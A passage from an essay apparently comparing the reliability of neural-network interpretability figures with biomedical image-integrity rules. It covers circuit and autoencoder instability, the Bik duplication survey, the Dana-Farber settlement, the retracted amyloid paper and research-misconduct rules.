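Changing the settings had larger effects. On the later-year task in one Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, but their error rates were 19% and 20%. A paper could print either diagram and report a similar error rate.

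The bootstrap result is compatible with Mahale's finding that the choice of prompts made almost no difference. Méloux and colleagues compared individual connections, while Mahale measured the effect on broad claims about layers and size, which can stay the same even when many connections change.

Small samples and rough estimates could produce the same instability, so Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that every behaviour has several equally good explanations. The stronger evidence for multiple explanations comes from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and a fourth. As Makou and colleagues recount, it listed every possible explanation for very small networks trained on logical functions. It found several circuits with no errors, and several valid interpretations of each circuit.

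Broad descriptions of a mechanism can be more stable than diagrams of its components. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens, and reported that the general method of solving a task stayed the same even as individual components changed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared Pythia models trained from different seeds. Attention heads that look back at the previous token developed in much the same way in each model, but their positions in the network were less consistent. A diagram of these heads in one model may therefore not fit another training run, even if both models have them.

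### Seeds that set the starting weights

Seeds matter much more when they determine a network's starting weights, as they do for sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found that pairs of autoencoders shared only a minority of their features. They then compared nine runs on Pythia 160M, and about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in another run responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair by a rule that favoured large differences, so it doesn't show how much such counterparts usually differ.

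A shared seed can also make results look more general than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Another team had used Gemma Scope to show that features in neighbouring layers match, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed.

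Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, those that fail to reappear, usually matter less. Removing them did little harm to the autoencoder's reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

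A label can therefore help predict whether a feature will recur, although this test left out the features between the two extremes. It is more reliable to train several autoencoders and count how many contain the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often. After some further training, these autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones.

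### Two explanations of the same small network

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions even about a network small enough to study completely. In one well-known case, the network takes two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects and must output the permutation equivalent to applying one after the other. These permutations form a mathematical group. There are only 120 of them, so researchers can test every pair.

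Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. On this account, the network turns the inputs a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and chooses the output c with the largest value of

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

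Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. When c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to give the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. It argues that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that put object 1 in position 5. The network can then identify the answer by elimination, as someone could work out a seating plan by asking whether each guest is in each chair.

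Stander and colleagues noticed the pattern in a chart of individual neurons, whose outputs took only a few distinct values. They then measured every neuron in 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six, and more than 99% showed the pattern at least to some degree. They also replaced the function that sets negative values to zero with one that makes them positive. The networks remained completely accurate and their error measure fell, a result that only the coset account explains, not the matrix account. Most of the earlier paper's evidence fitted both accounts, and Stander and colleagues could not find the rest of that evidence.

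*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In its account, the network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices only swap these vectors with one another, which is why neurons show both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

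They tested the explanations by trying to turn them into proofs. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the real network could differ from it. It then counts the inputs for which this difference is too small to change the answer. A good explanation should let the program prove high accuracy with less computation than trying every input would take.

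In 100 networks trained on five objects, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks, although all 100 show both patterns the earlier teams reported. A figure showing either pattern would therefore look just as convincing for a network that nobody can yet explain.

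Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe correctly, and got results in the same direction as Stander's. Passing those tests was therefore weaker evidence for the account than it had seemed. A failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation either, because the researcher must choose how to translate the explanation into a proof and may do it too cautiously.

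Lan and colleagues open their case for auditing guidelines with this dispute. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) later proved, for an idealised form of training, that each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation (one that cannot be split into smaller ones). Chughtai's, Stander's and Wu's teams had all observed this pattern, so by itself it does not show which account of the whole network is right.

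## Journal image rules and the survey of 20,621 biomedical papers

The teams that disagreed about group networks had all reported real measurements. Biomedical journals, by contrast, wrote their first detailed image rules to deal with authors who altered their pictures. The rules mainly concern western blots and micrographs.

A western blot tests samples for a particular protein. A lab separates the proteins in each sample by size, transfers them to a membrane and adds an antibody that binds to the protein of interest. Each sample has its own lane, where a dark band indicates that the protein is present and roughly how much of it there is. A micrograph is a photograph taken through a microscope, often of cells in which fluorescent labels mark certain proteins. It covers only a small part of the specimen, called a field, so researchers have to choose which fields to photograph and which photograph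 to publish.

### The Journal of Cell Biology's rules

In 2002 the Journal of Cell Biology began handling all its figures as electronic files. According to the journal's *History*, staff formatting an accepted paper noticed a western blot in which someone had changed the intensity of a single band. They obtained the original data and found that the change affected how readers would interpret the result. The journal revoked its acceptance, started screening every image in every accepted paper, and published guidelines in June 2003.

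Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct* lists the four basic rules of the journal's publisher, Rockefeller University Press:

- Authors may not enhance, hide, move, remove or add a specific feature within an image.
- Changes to brightness, contrast or colour balance must apply to the whole image and must not hide or misrepresent anything in the original.
- If a figure combines different gels, or separate parts of one gel, dividing lines and the legend must make this clear.
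- If authors cannot produce the original data on request, the journal may revoke its acceptance.

The second rule has two conditions because a uniform change can still remove evidence. A linear adjustment treats the value p of every pixel in the same way:

p′ = ap + b

Here a sets the contrast and b the brightness. Suppose 0 is white and 1 is black, and a blot has a strong band at 0.8, a faint band at 0.2 and a grey background at 0.1. With a = 2 and b = −0.5, the strong band reaches the maximum of 1, while the faint band and the background both drop to 0. The faint band disappears even though the author applied the same adjustment to every pixel. Setting white at 4 in the invented deadline figure hid the shading of "Thursday" in the same way.

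The journal also requires authors to disclose nonlinear adjustments, such as a change of gamma:

p′ = p^γ

With γ = 2, the strong band goes from 0.8 to 0.64 and the faint one from 0.2 to 0.04, so the strong band goes from four times as dark as the faint one to sixteen times as dark.

### What the journal found in accepted papers

The journal's staff inspected the images by eye. Changing the brightness and contrast on screen can reveal the edges of a pasted section, as a 2018 *Focus on* article in The Biologist explains. The check added about 30 minutes per paper, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education (2008). If something looked wrong, the staff asked for the original data.

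Helen Pearson reported in *Nature* in 2005 that Mike Rossner, then the journal's managing editor, estimated that roughly 20% of accepted manuscripts had at least one figure that needed to be remade. *The Biologist* later put the share at up to 25%. In the vast majority of these cases, the authors hadn't known they were breaking a rule. Pearson also describes a postdoctoral researcher whose work appeared in another journal. The researcher had pasted a band into a different position on a blot and reused bands from one blot in two figures. The researcher called one change a mistake and had thought the others acceptable because they made the figures clearer. The authors returned to their original data and published corrected figures that supported the same conclusions.

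The journal revoked acceptance of about 1% of the papers it had accepted, and The Biologist reports that this share hardly changed from 2002 to 2013. The journal revoked acceptance when four editors agreed that an alteration called a conclusion into question, and it did not investigate intent. The 1% also includes papers whose authors could not produce the original images. It is therefore better evidence of how often a figure failed to support a paper's conclusions than of how often someone meant to deceive, although Ira Mellman, the journal's editor, treated it as a fraud rate in a wire story, *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006).

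The published counts are not fully consistent. The Chronicle reported that by 2008 the editors had identified 250 papers with questionable figures and rejected 25 of them, or one in ten. The shares of 20–25% and 1% would instead imply that they rejected one in 20 to 25. The editors may have used a narrower definition of "questionable" in the 2008 count.

Some other journals later began to screen images, but The Biologist described the practice in 2018 as still far from standard. Many more journals copied the rules than checked whether authors followed them. In 2009, a committee of the US national academies that had studied the problem set no specific standards and concluded that researchers themselves are responsible for the integrity of their data.

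### Current rules on contrast, splicing and cropping

Many current policies still use the original wording. Elsevier, for example, says in *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation* that it based its policy on the Journal of Cell Biology's. Rockefeller University Press' *Editorial Policies* still require authors to apply contrast changes to the entire image, and now explicitly forbid erasing the background.

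Springer's guidance, *Digital image integrity*, is more detailed. Authors must apply any adjustment equally to the whole panel and its controls, and must not overexpose a blot until faint bands disappear. If they need high contrast, they should supply several exposures. They must also disclose thresholds and gamma changes in micrographs, define every colour scale and give the intensity levels. An interpretability team could apply those last requirements to a heat map almost unchanged.

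Both publishers let authors splice gel images, placing lanes side by side that were not neighbours on the original gel, as long as a visible line marks the join. Springer also tells authors to avoid comparing samples from different gels and not to combine cells from different microscope fields in one image. Rockefeller requires authors who reuse an image, including one of a control, to say so and justify it in the legend.

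Cropping is common. Khair (2021), in *Research integrity*, reports that the publisher Frontiers followed up on more than 4,000 manuscripts with cropped gels and blots in about a year. Springer accepts cropping that makes a figure clearer if the legend mentions it. It also asks for the uncropped blot, with the edges of the membrane visible, in a file that reviewers can see. A reader can then check whether the crop removed an extra band, which might show that the antibody also binds to another protein.

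Publishers differ in how much source data they require. The Journal of Experimental Medicine, also from Rockefeller, requires it for gels and western blots. According to its *Submission Guidelines*, reviewers of revised manuscripts will see the data and readers can download it. EMBO Press requires source data for every figure that shows experimental results.

They also differ on what happens when the original is missing. Springer tells authors who can't provide it to be ready to present replicates, which are images from repeats of the experiment. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, told editors in 2023 that replacement images are no substitute for missing raw data. COPE's position is safer because, although a good replicate may show that the effect is real, it can't show what the original looked like, and authors with several replicates can choose which one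 to send.

### How authors choose a "representative" image

Biologists often print one image and call it representative, which implies that their other images look similar. Neither Rockefeller's policy nor Springer's guidance calls for them to explain how they chose it. Springer requires the published image to represent the original data accurately, but an image can match its own file and still look unlike the others.

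The closest thing to a rule on selection is in *Restrictions on Image Manipulation* (2019), a training text from the Japanese medical research agency AMED. Under its guidance, trimming blank edges is harmless, but cutting out dead cells to show only living ones is falsification. In its example, a micrograph shows some cells that contain a protein and others that do not. An author may crop it to a part that shows this variation, but not to a part that contains only cells without the protein.

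Now suppose the author has taken 20 separate photographs, and the protein is missing from five. If the author prints one of those five, readers get the same false impression without any cropping. The printed image would match its source file, and the author would not have broken any of Rockefeller's or Springer's rules on altering images. Springer suggests showing additional fields in the supplement, but doesn't say how many or how to choose them.

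Authors made such choices long before they had image-editing software. Pearson writes that cell biologists used to go through rolls of film to get the perfect shot. In a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen's *Image Manipulation* (2016), a former ethnographer recalled a postdoctoral researcher whose gel had already shown that an experiment worked. The researcher planned to repeat the gel because it was not pretty enough to publish, and other scientists would take a good-looking gel as a sign of skill. This unreported rerun was probably harmless because the first gel gave the same answer, but the published picture would look the same if the first gel had given a different one.

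The Journal of Cell Biology does not let authors cite "data not shown". The rule prevents them from basing a claim on evidence readers can't see, but it doesn't require them to mention evidence they left out.

Some guidance goes further. *Collecting and presenting data*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB), tells authors who show representative data to indicate where readers can find the rest. QUAREP-LiMi's *Image format*, part of a set of checklists by microscopy researchers, warns against cherry-picking. It asks authors to show "the good, the bad and the ugly" and tells them to identify the population from which each image came. These steps would reveal much more than an uncropped file, although an author could still pick a flattering example of "the bad". Neither passage tells authors to report how many examples they examined or to select them by a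 fixed rule.

### 20,621 papers checked by eye

Screening at individual journals did not show how many flawed figures had been published elsewhere. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) sought to estimate this for duplicated images. It surveyed 20,621 papers that contained the term "Western blot" and were published between 1995 and 2014 in 40 journals from 14 publishers. About 40% of the papers came from PLoS One.

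Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, looked through all 20,621 papers on the publishers' websites, using only an ordinary colour-adjustment tool to examine suspicious images more closely. The other two researchers independently reviewed each paper she flagged, and a paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for 90.4% of the flagged papers. This procedure should produce few false alarms, but nobody checked the papers Bik passed, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

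They found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8%, and put each paper in the most serious category that applied.

| Category | What the figure contained | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | The same panel used for two different experiments | 230 | 29.4% |
| Duplication with repositioning | Overlapping images, one of them shifted, rotated or flipped | 356 | 45.5% |
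| Duplication with alteration | Copied bands or cells, or patches covering part of an image | 196 | 25.1% |

Many of the simple duplications were loading controls, bands of a common protein that show whether each lane received the same amount of material. The researchers did not count it as a problem if a lab used one control for several blots from the same experiment.

Bik and colleagues conclude that at least half of the problematic papers had features that suggest deliberate manipulation. They reason that shifting or altering an image takes conscious effort, whereas someone can easily insert the same file twice by mistake, but they acknowledge that they could not determine intent. The argument is strongest for duplication with alteration, since it is hard to copy a band within a blot by accident. It is weaker for repositioning, because the same pattern would appear if a lab took two overlapping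 photographs of one specimen and mislabeled one of them.

Journals that contacted authors about duplicated images found mostly mistakes. In *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication* (2018), Bik, Fang and three colleagues attributed most duplications in the journal Molecular and Cellular Biology to errors in preparing figures. The American Society for Microbiology also asked authors about duplicated images, and reported in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* that the most common reasons were placeholder images used twice by accident and control images that authors had reused on purpose in large experiments. These findings depend partly on what authors told the journals, so they may understate deliberate manipulation, but they are a good reason not to treat the label "suggestive" as a finding of misconduct.

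The 3.8% is much lower than the 20–25% of papers at the Journal of Cell Biology whose figures had to be remade, because the two numbers measure different things. The journal's staff counted any breach of its image rules. Bik and colleagues counted only duplications within one paper. They excluded unmarked splices and cleaned-up backgrounds, both of which the journal would have rejected, and also left out graphs, as well as images reused from other papers.

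The rate varied widely between journals, from one paper in 329 at the Journal of Cell Biology to 11 in 89 at the International Journal of Oncology. If the Journal of Cell Biology's true rate had been 3.8%, the chance of finding at most one case in 329 papers would have been roughly 1 in 25,000, so luck is a poor explanation. The journal's screening probably helped, but authors may also have prepared their figures more carefully for a journal known to check them, or sent doubtful papers elsewhere. Bik and colleagues add that the number of figures per paper may differ between journals.

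Under 2% of papers a year contained duplicated images before 2003, compared with around 4% or more in most years afterward. Image-editing software had become common by then, and authors increasingly made their own figures instead of using professional photographers. Older images also had lower resolution, which may have hidden some problems.

The researchers also took 559 of the problematic papers, checked 2,425 others by their first and last authors, and found duplications in 11.1%, almost three times the overall rate. They suspect that individual researchers have persistent habits in preparing figures, which would fit either carelessness or dishonesty.

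### Later surveys and their different samples

Later researchers have reported much higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) lists several earlier results alongside its own.

| Literature surveyed | Share of papers with image problems |
|---|---|
| 40 biomedical journals (Bik and colleagues) | 3.8% |
| Molecular and Cellular Biology | 6.1% |
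| Toxicology Reports | 16% |
| Animal studies of depression | 19% |
| Animal studies of brain injury after a type of stroke (Aquarius and colleagues) | 40% |

The rows in this table differ too much to show a rising trend. Two cover a single journal, two cover a single topic, and the researchers did not all count the same problems or use the same methods.

Aquarius and colleagues had planned to review treatments for the brain injury that follows bleeding around the brain. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, yet no treatment worked in patients. The researchers found this implausible, looked more closely and noticed duplicated images. They dropped the original question and counted problematic papers instead, and they openly listed this change to their preregistered plan. The 40% figure is a fair description of those 608 papers, but it is a poor guide to biomedicine in general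 because the researchers chose to survey this field after seeing that it had problems.

They also used software that compared each paper with a database of about 75 million scientific images to find pictures reused from other papers. Such reuse, which Bik and colleagues would not have counted, affected 133 of the 243 problematic papers. Overlaps within a single figure affected 102 papers, and overlaps between figures of the same paper affected 39. Some papers may have had both, so between 102 and 141 had a duplication of the kind Bik's team counted. That is 17% to 23% of the 608 papers, several times Bik's rate but far below 40%.

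The share of papers found to have image problems can depend on what counts as a problem, even within the same journals. An earlier study of 120 papers from three cancer journals reported duplicated images in 24.2%. Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same journals and found problems in 6.8%. They explain that many of the earlier cases involved images of the same experiment, which they did not consider inappropriate.

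Even within one dataset, the rate depends on which papers are included in the total. *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature* found manipulated images in about 6% of all the papers it surveyed, but unacceptable images in about 22% of those that reported gel experiments. A paper without gels can't contain a manipulated gel, so including such papers lowers the rate.

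None of these surveys could detect selection, because the researchers looked for repeated or altered images, and a genuine photograph chosen from 20 would not be flagged. Aquarius and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the images when a lab presents non-overlapping photographs of one specimen as different experiments. They began investigating because of a suspicious pattern, hundreds of successes in animals and none in patients, which could also come partly from labs publishing only their favourable results. If so, some of the 60% of papers without a detected problem may also be unrepresentative.

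### How often publishers corrected the record

Bik reported the problematic papers to the journals. The Scholarly Kitchen found that by May 2016, editors had retracted six papers, corrected or planned to correct 71, and decided to take no action on four. Bik had heard nothing about the other 700. This count dates from around the time the survey first appeared, so it doesn't show how many papers the journals eventually corrected.

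Aquarius and colleagues tracked the response for longer. They began posting their concerns publicly in August 2023 and made a final check of all the papers in July 2025.

| Publisher's response | Papers | Share of 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 55 | 22.6% |
| Retraction | 19 | 7.8% |
| Expression of concern | 7 | 2.9% |
| Notice of an investigation | 5 | 2.1% |
| None of these | 157 | 64.6% |

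Some publishers had much less than two years to respond, because the researchers kept finding problems during that time. Publishers also have to investigate before they act, and some may have been doing so privately. The researchers found new or unresolved problems in nine of the 55 corrected papers. One publisher initially replaced an image without telling readers. Before the survey, nobody had publicly flagged 231 of the 243 papers, although some were more than ten years old.

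Resolving an image concern at Molecular and Cellular Biology took an average of 30 minutes of staff time before publication and six hours after. The journal retracted about 10% of the papers with duplications. Bik and colleagues calculated that if the same share held across the literature, as many as 35,000 papers would be candidates for retraction, but one journal is weak evidence for so large an estimate.

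### Equivalent rules for interpretability figures

Most of the biomedical rules have a close counterpart in interpretability.

| Rule for a blot or micrograph | Counterpart for an interpretability figure |
|---|---|
| Adjust the whole image equally and erase nothing | Use one colour scale for all examples, and print its range and cut-off |
| Mark the join between spliced lanes | Mark cuts in a passage, and label examples that come from different datasets or runs |
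| Provide the uncropped blot | Provide the full passage with every token's activation, or the graph before pruning and grouping |
| Keep the source image and produce it on request | Keep the activations, prompts, seeds, weights and plotting code |
| Disclose a reused control | Say when several comparisons share one baseline run |
| Show the range of cells and name their population | Show examples from the whole activation range, and name the dataset and the rule for choosing features |

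The uncropped version of an interpretability figure is harder to read than an uncropped blot. Anyone who knows what a blot is can see an extra band on the full membrane, but an unpruned attribution graph can have millions of arrows. A team would need to publish the full graph as searchable data, along with its pruning rule. The full text around a highlighted phrase is much easier to provide.

Source data can be more useful in interpretability than in biomedicine. A biologist's source file shows that one blot is genuine, but a reader can't return to the same specimen and photograph the fields the author passed over. If a team releases its model, autoencoder, dataset and code, readers can recompute the activations behind a figure and inspect every feature the team left out. In the invented deadline example, they could draw their own random sample from the 16,000 features and check whether feature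 4,112 is typical.

This works only if the team releases the model as well as the figure's data. Even then, readers could examine only the autoencoder the team chose to publish and would not learn about runs with other seeds.

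## Two biomedical image investigations

Surveys can count suspicious figures, but establishing how each one came about and who was responsible takes an investigation. Two American cases are well documented from the first public criticism to an official outcome. In one, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston paid the US government $15 million after admitting that its researchers had published duplicated images. In the other, *Nature* retracted a much-cited Alzheimer's paper because of manipulated figures. Neither the settlement nor the retraction included an official finding that a particular person had meant to deceive.

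### The Dana-Farber papers

In January 2024 Sholto David, a molecular biologist who looks for image problems in published research, criticised dozens of papers by Dana-Farber researchers on the blog For Better Science. He pointed out similarities between images that were supposed to show different things. Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) reports that he reached Dana-Farber by following chains of co-authors from researchers he had already written about. Several of the institute's senior leaders, including its president and chief executive, had co-written papers he criticised.

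Dana-Farber soon asked journals to retract six of the 58 studies David had named. It also sought corrections to 31 others, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute to Pay $15 Million to Settle Fraud Allegations*. The institute's research integrity officer, Barrett Rollins, said at the time that image discrepancies in a paper are not evidence that an author intended to deceive, and that in the institute's experience such errors were often unintentional.

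In April 2024 David sued Dana-Farber under the False Claims Act. This law lets a private person sue an organisation on the government's behalf for obtaining federal money through false statements, and keep part of what the government recovers. The complaint remained sealed while the Department of Justice investigated.

The parties settled in December 2025. Dana-Farber admitted some of the alleged facts, and no court ruled on the rest. The table separates the admitted facts from the other allegations, based on Retraction Watch's description of the complaint and the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*.

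| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| 95 studies reflect a pattern of fraud | Alleged in David's complaint |
| 14 publications contained misrepresented or duplicated images and data | Admitted by Dana-Farber |
| A supervising researcher did not exercise enough oversight, and the institute spent grant money it was not entitled to spend | Admitted by Dana-Farber |
| Another researcher won four grants after citing an article without disclosing that some of its images and data were misrepresented or duplicated | Admitted by Dana-Farber |
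| Dana-Farber caused false claims for federal money | Alleged by the government, with no determination of liability |

The 14 publications reported research funded by six grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Some images were each used to represent more than one experimental condition, mouse or point in time. Some appeared rotated, magnified or stretched. Bik and colleagues would have counted a rotated duplicate as a sign of deliberate manipulation, but the settlement did not establish whether anyone had acted deliberately. Eugenie Reich, one of David's lawyers, said the agreement concerned a repeated failure to supervise that had produced flawed data, and distinguished this from fraud or misconduct.

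The article cited in the four grant applications appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2015. The journal published two corrections to the article's images in 2024, but these did not change the applications, and the government's case was about what NIH had been told when it awarded the money. *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting* (2025), which the law firm WilmerHale wrote for its clients, advises research institutions to check grant applications for misleading statements.

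More than $8.5 million of the payment was restitution, and David received $2.625 million, or 17.5%. Dana-Farber got credit for cooperating, which included volunteering allegations the government had not known about. The case took 20 months from filing to settlement. Eva Gunasekera, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Retraction Watch that such cases usually take at least three years. Reich noted that most of the evidence had been public for a long time, which probably helped.

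### The 2006 amyloid-beta paper

Amyloid-beta is a protein fragment that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2006, Sylvain Lesné and colleagues in Karen Ashe's laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that they had isolated one cluster of it from the brains of forgetful mice. Young rats injected with the cluster also had trouble remembering. The team called it Aβ*56 because its mass was about 56 kilodaltons, which they read from the position of a band on western blots. The case for Aβ*56 therefore depended heavily on those images. Other researchers cited the paper nearly 2,500 times.

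Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist and physician at Vanderbilt University, came across the images in 2021 while examining the research behind an unrelated Alzheimer's drug. The journalist Charles Piller reported this in *Science* in July 2022. Schrag compared bands within the published blots and found some that looked like copies of one another. When Schrag matched the contrast of two sets of bands and overlaid them, their correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean identical. *Science* asked independent image analysts, including Bik, and several Alzheimer's researchers to review the evidence, and they broadly agreed with Schrag.

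Schrag worked only from published images. He called the similarities red flags but did not accuse anyone of fraud, and said that proof would require the original, complete pictures. The University of Minnesota began reviewing Lesné's work in June 2022, and the next month *Nature* added a note to the paper warning readers to use the results with caution.

In 2024 Ashe wrote on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers, that several figures had clearly been manipulated. Ashe reported learning of this only two years earlier, but accepted ultimate responsibility as the senior author. Ashe had first argued that a correction would be enough, but every author except Lesné later agreed to a retraction. *Nature* retracted the paper on 24 June 2024, citing signs of splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool. Lesné did not reply to *Science*'s requests for comment.

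Shortly before the retraction, the university told *Nature* that it had reviewed two of the images and closed that review without finding misconduct, but it did not mention several other questioned figures in the same paper. The two decisions are compatible because an editor can retract a paper once its figures are unreliable, whoever altered them, while a university that finds misconduct has to identify the person responsible and show more than honest error.

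Ashe maintained that the manipulation did not affect the paper's conclusions, and in 2024 her laboratory published a new study in *iScience* that again reported memory problems in mice given Aβ*56. Others were less convinced, partly because Dennis Selkoe's laboratory at Harvard had not found the cluster when it looked in human samples. Even if Aβ*56 turns out to matter, that would not make up for the inaccurate figures, because readers of the 2006 paper needed to see the original blots to judge how well the experiment supported its conclusion.

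### The federal definition of falsification

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2024) defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, carrying out or reviewing research, or in reporting its results. Honest errors and differences of opinion do not count. Fabrication is making up data. Falsification includes changing or omitting data or results so that the research record does not represent the research accurately, which means someone can falsify a result without altering an image.

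An omission that makes the research record inaccurate counts as misconduct only if the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. Investigators must show that all of this is more likely than not. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* explains that, under the revised rule, recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Senior authors who fail to supervise, as in the Dana-Farber settlement, might therefore be reckless if they ignore specific warnings about a junior colleague's images, but inattention alone may not be enough.

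The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the revised rule, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct*, in September 2024. Institutions must use it for allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Final Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations*. The public allegations in both cases are older, so the previous rule would normally govern them, although its definition of falsification was essentially the same.

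In a Canadian case from November 2026, investigators treated an omission as falsification. *The Lancet* had published a report in 2006 that attributed a baby's death from opioid poisoning to codeine passed on through breast milk. According to Retraction Watch's *Lancet retracts report by former SickKids pediatrician on infant's death* (2026), an inquiry by the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto concluded that the authors had falsified the report by leaving out key data, and the journal retracted it. Alberga (2026) reports in *The fallout of a Lancet study retracted* that the missing data included the concentrations of codeine and acetaminophen in the baby's blood and the presence of codeine in the stomach. These measurements bear directly on the report's main point, which was how the drug reached the baby. US rules did not apply, but the reasoning closely matches the US definition of falsification.

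### Whether hand-picked examples could qualify

Undisclosed selection could meet the definition in an extreme case. Suppose the team behind the invented deadline figure had read 300 features, judged 280 of them meaningless, and printed four of the remaining 20 under the caption "typical features". The team would have known the caption was false, and it would have badly misled readers about the results. An investigator would have good grounds to call this falsification by omission.

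If the caption instead read "example features", a finding of misconduct would be much less likely, even though the omission could mislead readers just as badly. The team would have made no explicit claim about the other 296 features, and it could argue that readers know examples are usually chosen for clarity. It could also point out that many interpretability papers print hand-picked examples. A significant departure from accepted practice is harder to prove when the field's norms are weak.

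A team that had examined only a few features and believed they were typical would have an even stronger defence. Misconduct rules are therefore poorly suited to preventing the unintended selection that Simmons, Gelman and their colleagues described. Requiring teams to report how many features they examined would help more, and anyone who gave a false count could no longer claim that the omission was customary.

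### Privately funded AI laboratories

The HHS rule covers institutions that receive research money from the Public Health Service, which includes NIH. Mondaq's *Research Misconduct ORI Issues Final Rule With Modernized and Streamlined Regulations* lists universities, medical schools and hospitals among them. Other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation, have their own rules, which define misconduct in much the same way. So a university group that studies neural networks with a federal grant is probably covered by one of these rules.

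These rules do not cover an AI company that pays for its own interpretability research. If such a company published a misleading figure of a circuit in its own model, no federal research office would have jurisdiction merely because the figure was misleading. The company could investigate its own staff, and a journal or conference could retract the paper. But if the company published only on its own website, there would be no outside editor, and readers would depend on the company to correct the figure.

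The False Claims Act is broader in one respect, because it applies to federal contracts as well as research grants. A company that knowingly used a false figure to sell a deception monitor to a government agency could in principle face the same kind of suit as Dana-Farber. But the suit would require a claim for government money and a falsehood that mattered to the agency's decision. An exaggerated figure in an ordinary research paper would not meet those conditions.

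### The National Academies on delay

In November 2026 a committee of the US National Academies published *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record* (2026), which makes recommendations on corrections and retractions. It concluded that editors should judge a paper's reliability separately from any university inquiry into misconduct, although editors and universities should share information. Editors would then be able to act before a university decides who altered an image and why.

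News coverage emphasised a 12-week deadline. Wen Lele (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese summary of a story in *Nature*, reports that editors should finish most reviews within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. The National Academies' own timetable, in *Corrections and Retractions*, is somewhat looser:

| Time since the editor learned of the concern | What should have happened |
|---|---|
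| 4 weeks | The editor has assessed the concern |
| 12 weeks | The journal has published a final or interim notice, or is deciding what to do |
| 25 weeks | The journal has resolved most cases |

The committee describes these as ideals and accepts that complex cases will take longer. By this timetable, *Nature* was quick to warn readers about the amyloid paper, posting its note about a week before the *Science* article appeared. It then took just over 100 weeks to retract the paper, about four times the recommended limit. A disagreement about whether a correction would be enough took up part of that time.

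Nobody knows how unusual such delays are, because journals rarely disclose when they first heard of a problem. Wen reports that the committee wants them to start disclosing this. In the available data, retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, but that figure combines the time it took someone to notice a problem with the time the journal took to act. The Committee on Publication Ethics asks journals to respond promptly but sets no deadline.

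The National Academies also recommend that journals look for problems instead of waiting for complaints, for example by auditing everything they have published or monitoring sites where readers discuss papers. C. K. Gunsalus, a research ethics specialist, called the timetable and the active searching sensible and useful. But Gunsalus said some of the other recommendations, such as asking researchers to remain responsible for their papers after publication, restate familiar norms that are hard to enforce.

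Randy Schekman, who chaired the committee, hopes that faster and more transparent procedures will also make it easier for authors to admit honest mistakes. Another member, Dorothy Bishop, said that authors should not associate a retraction with the stigma of misconduct. The National Academies had planned to release the report on 19 November but postponed it to the 24th after finding incorrect first names in some of the references. In their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), they explained that staff had added references during revision without a final check, and that they had now verified every citation. The mistake was small, but unlike many correction notices, the statement identified the error, its cause and its effect on the conclusions.

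### Critics, interests and missing originals

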